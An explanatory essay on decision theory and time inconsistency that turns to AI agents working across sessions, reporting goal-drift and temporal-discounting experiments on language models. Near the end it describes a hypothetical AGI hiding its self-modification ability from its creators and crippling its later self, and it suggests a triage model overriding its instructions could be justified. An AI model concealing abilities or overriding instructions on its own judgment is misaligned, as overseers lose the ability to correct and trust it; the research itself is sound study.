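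An agent can choose differently when it selects a whole policy than when it selects a single act. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) describes a thousand identical agents who each learn their own serial number. Each can pay $1 to volunteer. If anyone volunteers, everyone who didn't gets $1 million, but volunteers get nothing. Before learning their numbers, they would all like a policy on which only agent 1 volunteers, since it gives each of them a 99.9 percent chance of $1 million. They would still have to settle on the same number. Once one of them learns that she is agent 1, following the policy means losing $1 and getting nothing in return.

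### If the program had answered differently

Functional decision theory tells an agent with beliefs *P* and observations *x* to choose

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = the act *a* that maximizes E[*U* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*)].

Here *U* is how good the result is, and "do" means supposing that the decision procedure gives the answer *a*. *G* is a graph of what else would then be different. It has to show that the driver would have predicted differently if the hitchhiker's procedure had given a different answer.

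But suppose his procedure is a fixed computation that outputs "pay" when given these inputs. That output is then a mathematical fact, and supposing that the procedure outputs "refuse" is like supposing that 7 + 5 is 13. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they don't know how to construct such a graph in general. *A cat-belling problem for FDT* (jessicata, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the problem can't be solved because the required "computational logical counterfactuals" don't exist. If so, functional decision theory is ill-defined.

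We can test an ordinary counterfactual, such as what would have happened if someone had struck a match, by striking similar matches. But a deterministic program always gives the same answer to the same input, so we can't test what would have happened if it had given a different one. The story *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) shows how this could be abused. A delivery robot guarantees the shortest route but takes an hour. When the customer produces a route that would have taken 15 minutes, the robot replies that if it had gone that way, the trip would have taken six hours.

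If jessicata is right, two people could build agents that both follow the formula but behave differently. In one agent's graph, the driver's prediction might change with the agent's answer. Using the figures above, that agent would pay. In the other's graph, the prediction might stay the same, and that agent would keep the money, since paying would lose it $1,000 and gain it nothing. We couldn't use the formula to work out which graph was correct, so the advice would really come from whoever drew the graph. A graph might still work well in practice, but we couldn't use the theory to explain why it was the right one.

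*Operationalizing FDT* tries to repair the problem by defining the "do" in the formula, using Parfit's hitchhiker as its example, while *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* tries to avoid it by setting logical counterfactuals aside. jessicata's argument applies only to functional decision theory, not to timeless or updateless decision theory. It also doesn't affect Greene's case for paying, which needs only the probability of a rescue for people who would pay and for people who wouldn't.

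### Does doing better show that you are rational?

Greene and Yudkowsky both appeal to success, since people who would pay usually get home and the others usually don't. Greene thinks a theory of rationality should recommend ways of deciding that reliably get people what they value, given their beliefs. He contrasts this with starting from principles that seem obvious, such as always choosing what is best now, and accepting whatever losses result.

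Defenders of causal decision theory reply that the predictor rewards irrational people. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, accepts that when the boxes are transparent, people who leave the $1,000 do better, but maintains that the rational choice is to take both boxes. The philosopher David Lewis made a similar argument about the original problem.

Greene answers that the driver doesn't care whether people are rational. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating her has a good reason to pay even according to causal decision theory, and she would rescue him. If he were likely to keep the money irrationally, despite the guilt, she would leave him behind.

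Arntzenius and colleagues said that rational agents in such cases suffer because they can't bind themselves. Greene replies that we might as well say that the hitchhiker suffers because he lacks charm, since a charming enough man could persuade the driver to take him for free. The hitchhiker misses the rescue because he would keep the money. That explanation seems right, but it doesn't show that keeping the money is irrational. Greene accepts that we could still defend the usual theory if we were willing to call rationality a liability.

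Yudkowsky adds that a causal agent who could irrevocably resolve before the prediction to take only B would do so, since the resolution would cause the predictor to put $1 million in the box. If he can't, he takes both boxes. Yet someone who decides on the spot to take only B gets the same $1 million as someone who resolved to do so earlier. Yudkowsky suggests that an agent is inconsistent if his choice depends on when he decides, even though the timing doesn't affect what he gets. A causal theorist can reply that the timing does matter, because only an early resolution causes the predictor to put the money there.

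Evidential decision theory fails Yudkowsky's test in another case. You drink one of two sodas, with an even chance of each. One gives you an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and wins you $1 million. The other gives you an unconscious desire for vanilla and wins you nothing. You then choose an ice cream, and vanilla comes with $1,000. Of the people who chose each flavour in the past, 90 percent had drunk the matching soda.

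If an evidential agent commits to a flavour before drinking, she learns nothing about the soda from her choice, so vanilla has an expected value of $501,000 and chocolate $500,000. If she decides afterwards, the expected values are $101,000 for vanilla and $900,000 for chocolate, so she chooses chocolate. She would have liked to bind herself to vanilla, although when she decides doesn't affect which soda she gets. Yudkowsky concedes that he needs a further argument to show that consistency should be judged by outcomes alone.

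### DiGiovanni's two decision-makers

DiGiovanni defends time-slice rationality against the updateless answer. On his view, the man in the desert and the man in the city are two decision-makers who share most of their values but have different information. The first should bind the second if he really can, because then he will get home, and explaining this doesn't require updateless decision theory. But merely intending that the man in the city will pay doesn't bind him. It doesn't oblige him to pay either, just as announcing your support for a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it.

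One objection is that the man in the city will pay because he will see that paying is rational. DiGiovanni asks what makes it rational. If rationality is about winning, the man in the city wins by keeping his money. A prediction that he would pay could benefit him only earlier, when he was still in the desert.

Another objection is that people could hardly act at all if intentions had no authority, because some time always passes between intending and acting. DiGiovanni replies that usually nothing relevant changes in between, so the later self has the same reasons as the earlier one. In other cases, forming the intention sets off the behaviour, and the later self has nothing left to decide. The hitchhiker's case is different because, once in the city, he still has a decision to make and knows something he didn't know in the desert.

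People do often get their later selves to do unwelcome things. DiGiovanni thinks this works because the later self comes to see the choice differently. Someone who has worked up the willpower to go to the gym may find it easier to exercise than to go home, and someone who promised to keep a secret may want to keep it out of conscience. He finds it hard to imagine working himself up so much that, with both boxes open in front of him, he would feel worse taking the extra $1,000 than leaving it. This is less convincing for the hitchhiker, because most people would feel bad about cheating someone who had just saved their life, so we have to stipulate that the hitchhiker would not.

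DiGiovanni says that wanting the million gives the later self no reason to leave the $1,000, because he can already see whether the million is there, and nothing he does now can make it more likely to be there. If the earlier self failed to bind him, the earlier self is at fault.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom DiGiovanni quotes, questions why the hitchhiker needs to bind himself at all. In the desert, the hitchhiker would gladly set up a bomb that would blow off his arm in the city if he didn't pay. With the bomb in place, he would pay, so Carlsmith asks why he shouldn't skip the trouble and expense of the bomb and just pay.

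DiGiovanni answers with the example of the hitchhiker's mother, who values his survival as much as he does. She finds him safe in the city with the driver, who is frail and harmless and demands that she burn $5. Nobody would ask why she doesn't just do it. She is glad her son is alive, but burning the money would do nothing for him. DiGiovanni thinks the hitchhiker is in the same position once he reaches the city. The bomb would give him a reason to pay by changing what happens if he doesn't, and without it he has none.

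The comparison leaves out the driver's prediction. She rescued the hitchhiker because she expected him to pay, but her decision didn't depend on what his mother would do. To make the cases more alike, suppose the driver rescued him because she predicted that his mother would pay her $1,000. Many people would then think the mother ought to pay, perhaps out of gratitude or fairness. If the mother cares about neither, as we stipulated for her son, it is again hard to say what she would gain by paying. So Carlsmith's question has most force for someone who already thinks of the traveller as one agent who made the trip and now owes the fare.

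DiGiovanni agrees that it may be useful to convince yourself in advance that updateless decision theory is true. Someone in the desert who expects to believe it in the city is more likely to get a lift. But he thinks people also use the theory in cases without this benefit. For example, they may reason about whether they exist as if they were choosing a policy before knowing that they would exist, although no earlier self was ever in that position and wanted to bind them.

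A time-slice theorist can reject the updateless answer and still take only box B in the original problem. A reader commenting on DiGiovanni's post suggests combining time-slice rationality with functional decision theory. Such an agent would take only B when she couldn't see inside, because her choice and the prediction would depend on the same procedure, but she would take both boxes once she saw the million.

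### Which travellers to count

Suppose 200 people break down in the desert, 100 who would pay and 100 who wouldn't. The driver rescues 90 of the first group and 10 of the second. Counting everyone who broke down, those who would pay average $899,100 and the others average $100,000. But among the people who reach the city, those who pay end up with $999,000 and those who refuse end up with $1,000,000.

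Greene and Yudkowsky count the outcomes for everyone who broke down, while DiGiovanni compares the options of someone who has reached the city, so both sides can say that their advice leads to success. A defender of the updateless answer may say that paying is the most profitable policy even for the man in the city. DiGiovanni replies that it is most profitable only from the standpoint of someone who is uncertain about the rescue, and the man in the city knows he was rescued. Insisting on the earlier standpoint assumes the conclusion, though Greene could fairly say the same about insisting on the later one.

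According to *Functional decision theory*, a discussion on LessWrong, many of the theory's supporters also reply that if the predictor works by simulating you, you can't be sure you aren't the simulation. Applied to the hitchhiker, this would give the man in the city a reason to pay, since he might be part of the driver's prediction and his answer might still get someone rescued. But this works only if he cares about the real man in the desert. The reply also changes the case, because he no longer knows that the rescue has already happened.

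The earlier standpoint is harder to take when doing so would be fatal. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* discusses a case in which you must take one of two open boxes. You can see a bomb in the left box that will kill you if you take that box, and taking the right box costs $100. A predictor put the bomb there only if it predicted that you would choose the right box on seeing it, and it is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. Functional decision theory recommends the left box because, before you look, a policy of choosing left carries a negligible risk of death, while a policy of choosing right almost certainly costs you $100.

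Under Gauthier's test for plans, the hitchhiker can pay and you can still refuse the bomb. The hitchhiker is better off paying in the city than he would have been without his plan, stuck in the desert. If you see the bomb, carrying out your plan will kill you, so you may abandon the plan and pay the $100. But the predictor would foresee that too, so if you follow Gauthier's test, you will nearly always find a bomb in the left box and lose $100. If we measure success from before the prediction, his test therefore does worse than the policy of taking the left box even when you see the bomb.

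## An AI agent on a long task

Unlike the hitchhiker, who still remembers the desert when he reaches the city, an AI agent may remember nothing of the earlier part of its own task. Most current agents run on a language model, a program that reads a stretch of text and writes what should come next. The model's working memory is its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. Suppose a small firm has an agent pay its bills for a year, and the window holds a few days' work. The agent then works in sessions, and in each new session it knows about the earlier ones only from the owner's instructions and the notes and files saved during them.

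### What one session can leave to the next

Suppose Monday's session finds a mistake in an invoice and writes in its notes, "Don't pay invoice 114 until the supplier answers." This is binding by decision alone, because Thursday's session can still pay the invoice, and paying it would have the same results as before. The note may be enough anyway. On Ferrero's account, a decision guides later conduct because the later self remembers the conclusion and accepts it again. If the note also gives the reason, Thursday's session can check the conclusion instead of taking it on trust.

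Stored files can bind later sessions more firmly. Monday's session could move the payment file to a folder that only the owner can open, so that Thursday's session could not pay. Monday's session could also store a finished letter of complaint, which would change the payoffs by making the dispute less work to pursue.

The owner's instructions come from outside the series of sessions. An instruction such as "Hold disputed invoices" binds the agent no more than a note does if the agent can ignore it. But instructions also set the goal by which a session compares its options. If the owner adds that every late fee will count against the agent's score, and the score affects what the agent does, she changes its payoffs.

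The comparison with a person's selves soon fails. Ruth's selves disagree because the effort of paying is close in time for one of them and distant for another. Two sessions of the agent run the same model, so if they act differently, the cause must be chance or a difference in the text they are given. It is also unclear whether the agent itself loses anything. The firm pays the late fee, and we needn't assume the agent minds, so it is safer here to measure losses by the owner's goal.

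A person's memories are nearly always her own, but a session can inherit notes written by a different model or an intruder, and it has no other memory to check them against. It is like Hedden's Lefty, who can weigh what she seems to remember without knowing whether she is the same person as Pre. Several sessions can also run at once, each with a copy of Monday's notes, so there may be no single later self to bind.

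### A planning horizon that moves

Researchers studied how artificial agents plan, in a more abstract form, well before language models could carry out long tasks. Their agent receives a reward at each step and chooses actions that maximize the total over some stretch of the future. The agent's behavior depends heavily on whether that stretch has a fixed end or moves forward with the agent.

Suppose the bill-paying agent can end a monthly late fee of 10 by doing a chore that costs 26. As in Ruth's case, there are twelve bills, and each one paid late brings a fee the following month. The agent counts costs in full for this month and the next two, and ignores everything later. The chore costs 26 and skipping it costs two fees, or 20, so the agent skips it. The next month, its horizon has moved forward a month, and it makes the same comparison. It never does the chore and pays 120 in fees over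 the year. If it looked three months ahead instead of two, it would compare 26 with 30 and do the chore at once.

This agent is short-sighted, but it doesn't break any plan, because it never planned to do the chore. *Time Consistent Discounting* gives an example in which a moving horizon makes the agent break its plan. A prize is worth 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on, and the agent can take it only once. At each step, the agent counts only the rewards at that step and the next. At step 1, it plans to wait and take 2/3 at step 2. At step 2, it also counts the 3/4 available at step 3, so it waits again. It repeats this at every step, so it never takes the prize and gets nothing.

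An agent with a fixed lifetime of ten steps would plan to take the prize at step 10, when it is worth 10/11, and would still want to do so at every later step. An agent that discounted each further step by a tenth would plan to take the prize at step 3, when its discounted value is 0.81 × 0.75, or about 0.61, and would also carry out its plan.

The general condition is simple. Let *d*ₜᵏ be the weight that the agent at step *k* gives to a reward at step *t*. The agent keeps to its plans in every possible environment if and only if, for each *k*, there is a single number αₖ such that

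*d*ₜᵏ = αₖ*d*ₜ¹ for every *t* from *k* onwards.

The weights at any later step must be the original weights, all multiplied by the same number. The moving horizon does not meet this condition, because a reward at step 3 has a weight of 0 when considered at step 1 and a weight of 1 when considered at step 2, and 0 multiplied by any number is still 0. A fixed lifetime does meet it, because every step up to the end always has a weight of 1.

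Lattimore and Hutter, who proved this result, also showed that the agent's loss by its original standard depends on how much its weights change, so small departures from the condition, such as rounding errors in an otherwise consistent agent, do limited harm. They note that many game-playing programs look a fixed number of moves ahead and seldom have serious problems, probably because few games reward endless waiting.

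*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) gives its agents a fixed lifetime for this reason. It calls time inconsistency an artifact of bad planning, in which the agent wrongly predicts its own actions. That explanation fits the agent waiting for a bigger prize, but not sophisticated Ruth, who predicts her actions correctly and still pays late.

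One drawback of a fixed lifetime is that someone has to know when the task will end. Suppose the bill-paying agent counts only fees from this year's bills and first learns about the chore in month 11. It compares 26 with two fees and leaves the chore undone. That is sensible if the account is about to close, but otherwise the firm will keep paying fees after the agent's lifetime ends.

Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, asked what an artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's, would do if it disagreed with its later selves. Suppose it divides the value of a reward *t* days away by 1 + *t*, and can have either 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday. On Monday, the 16 is worth 8 to it and the 30 is worth 10, so it wants to wait for the 30. On Tuesday, the 16 is worth 16 and the 30 is worth 15, so it takes the 16.

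If the system could rewrite its own preferences, it could divide by 1 + *t* + *m* instead, where *m* is the number of days since the change. On Tuesday it would again compare 8 with 10 and wait. The change works because every date keeps the weight it had on Monday, which satisfies Lattimore and Hutter's condition. Miller and Yampolskiy also gave reasons a system might not make the change. Its creators might have prevented it, or it might prefer to hide the ability from them. It might also bind its later self by making that self less intelligent or less well informed, so that it would trust the old plan over its own judgement.

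They thought a system whose preferences emerged unpredictably would almost certainly be time-inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are inconsistent. That doesn't follow unless the process that forms the preferences is about as likely to produce one way of discounting as another. Their system also has an explicit formula for its preferences, while today's agents mostly receive their goals as written instructions, so we have to find out by experiment whether today's agents keep to them.

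### Keeping a goal under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a portfolio of shares in a simulation. The standing instructions told the model either to maximize profit or to minimize carbon emissions. Over 30 simulated quarters, the model received news articles and investor emails in favor of the opposite goal, but no orders to change. The researchers scored drift from 0 to 1. If a model put 80 percent of its budget into the right shares without this pressure and 60 percent with it, its score was 0.2.

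All four models drifted when the instructions only stated the goal. Their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling them to ignore the other goal greatly reduced the drift.

In a harder test, the models had to pursue profit for a while as a means to an end and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift in its purchases in 240 runs, some with more than 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) before the switch. The models were generally worse at selling the shares they already held than at choosing new ones.

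To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with a single token repeated to the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. When they replaced the model's earlier replies with random characters, drift increased with the number of replaced replies. This suggests that models tend to continue patterns in their record, although most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

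*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, and ran each test ten times. Under the same kind of pressure, all the newer models kept to the profit goal for 30 steps with almost no drift. The researchers then had them take over from a GPT-4o mini that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

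GPT-5.1 was the only model that also recovered consistently when the inherited record contained a long phase spent on the other goal. The other models put new money into the right shares but failed to sell the wrong ones. The effect depends heavily on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where the task was to rank patients, most models recovered much better from a bad record.

An inherited record of lapses makes further lapses more likely, as Ruth's record of late payments does. But Ainslie's recovering alcoholic drinks because he no longer expects to stay sober, while a model that drifts may just be continuing a pattern, without having come to prefer the other goal. These experiments measure behaviour, and Arike and colleagues make no claims about the models' internal states.

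The standing instructions also remained in the models' working memory throughout. The experiments therefore show how competing text can affect a model's pursuit of a goal it can still read. They don't test whether the goal survives when only notes remain from the earlier work. The takeover test comes closest to that situation, because the model has to continue work it didn't do.

### Changing course for a good reason

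Suppose the owner writes on Wednesday that she has settled the dispute by phone and that the agent should pay invoice 114. Thursday's session should then drop Monday's plan. It should keep the plan if the supplier has only sent an angry demand for payment, because the demand adds no evidence about the mistake and the supplier has no authority to instruct the agent. Both messages conflict with the session's notes, so a test that counted only departures from the notes would not separate justified departures from unjustified ones.

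Menon and colleagues tested whether models accept a legitimate change of goal. After a model had maximized profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote its standing instructions to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently made the mistake of continuing to maximize profit, although Sonnet usually switched when it could reason before acting. These two models may not have noticed the change, since the researchers edited the original instructions without sending a message about it.

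In another test, the models had standing instructions to pursue profit, and a user's message immediately afterwards told them to keep emissions low. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the standing instructions every time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard Sonnet mostly followed the message. Menon and colleagues count following the message as a failure, because standing instructions are supposed to take priority. In the firm, whether it was a failure would depend on whether the message came from the owner or from a supplier.

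Some of the measured drift may also be a reasonable response to unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini often fell short of the profit goal when the instructions didn't say that its budget included the shares it already held, but it kept to the goal when they did.

In the emergency-room simulation, the models had instructions to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, and critically ill patients had a 20 percent chance of dying at each step. A model that moved a dying, uninsured patient to the front would count as drifting, because the score measures obedience to the original instruction. But many people would think the model had an excellent reason to disobey.

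### Sooner or later

Keeping a goal under pressure is different from resisting an early reward. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested four older models for this kind of reversal, asking each the same question 100 times. GPT-4 never reversed its choice, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro always did, and Llama 3 70B did 93 times.

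When a question compared two choices, Bini and colleagues put both in one prompt, so no month passed between them. The answers show how a model ranks two pairs of dates on one occasion, but not whether its bias would return later, as Ruth's does every month. The reversal is also a standard example in economics, so a model may be reproducing descriptions of people from its training data.

The same limit applies to *Utility Engineering* (2025), which reports how much money GPT-4o would need to receive after various delays to give up $1,000 now. A hyperbolic curve closely fitted its answers, and such curves fitted the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones. An agent that applied hyperbolic discounting afresh each day would reverse some of its earlier preferences, but GPT-4o's answers about the future don't show that it would apply discounting this way.

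Other measurements suggest that models are patient but inconsistent. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used a standard questionnaire to estimate *k* in the formula 1/(1 + *kD*), the present value of a dollar received in *D* days. For people, *k* is about 0.013, so $100 in 30 days is worth about $72 now. For the models, it was below 0.005, so the same $100 is worth at least $87. Reasoning step by step made a small model more biased towards the present and a somewhat larger one more patient.

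They also asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, given a deadline of one to five years that only the smaller sum could meet. Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, chose the larger sum about half the time, but its choice depended on the order of the options, so this is not good evidence of patience. Only leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude models, chose correctly at least 95 percent of the time.

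The wording of a request can also change how patient a model appears. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, found that DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later rewards when prompted to favour the future. This shows that a model can follow an instruction about patience, which is useful in an assistant, but it doesn't show how patient the model is without one.

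Even a stable pattern of choices can have more than one explanation. The agent that never does the chore may give later fees no weight, or it may be unable to plan far enough ahead to count them. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates preferences together with discounting, limited planning, random error and a tendency to repeat earlier actions. It tests models in three games in which an individual's interests conflict with the group's or the environment's. Preferences measured with 15 standard tests did not consistently predict behaviour in the games, but a model of behaviour fitted to one game predicted choices in the others with some success.

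Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *What Do LLMs Want?* when they moved from simple choices about sharing money to a simulated job search, in which a model accepts or rejects a series of offers. They could estimate how much the model discounted the future, but its job-search choices were harder to explain by any consistent set of preferences than its choices about sharing money.

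A better test of whether models reverse their choices would ask for a model's plan in advance and then offer the early reward repeatedly. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) adapts Mischel's experiments with children in this way. At each step, the model can take a small reward or keep waiting for a larger one that is certain to come. If a model said it would wait and then took the small reward, that would be closer to Ruth's reversal, though the growing record of its earlier replies might be the cause.

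### Promises that others could check

Parfit's driver rescues the hitchhiker only if she can tell that he will pay. People are what Gauthier called "translucent", meaning that others can judge their intentions better than by guesswork but not with certainty. Some people hope that AI systems could be more transparent, because a program is in principle easier to inspect than a brain. If researchers could verify an AI system's commitments, the system might offer guarantees about safety in return for promises from people. People would then need a way to make their own promises credible. The same methods could also make threats more credible.

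Inspecting a model for a promise is difficult because the representation an inspector finds might not be what would make the model keep it. Rios-Sialer and colleagues could read Qwen3-4B's preference for sooner or later rewards most accurately from layer 26, with about 99 percent accuracy, but changing the activity in that layer had little effect on the model's choices. Changing the activity a few layers earlier more than tripled the odds of a long-term answer.

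The promise would also have to hold in later sessions, which have notes and messages that the session making it never saw. The owner can change the instructions too. If the bill-paying agent promises to pay a supplier promptly and the owner then tells it to wait, a well-behaved agent will wait, so the supplier needs a commitment from the owner as well as from the agent.
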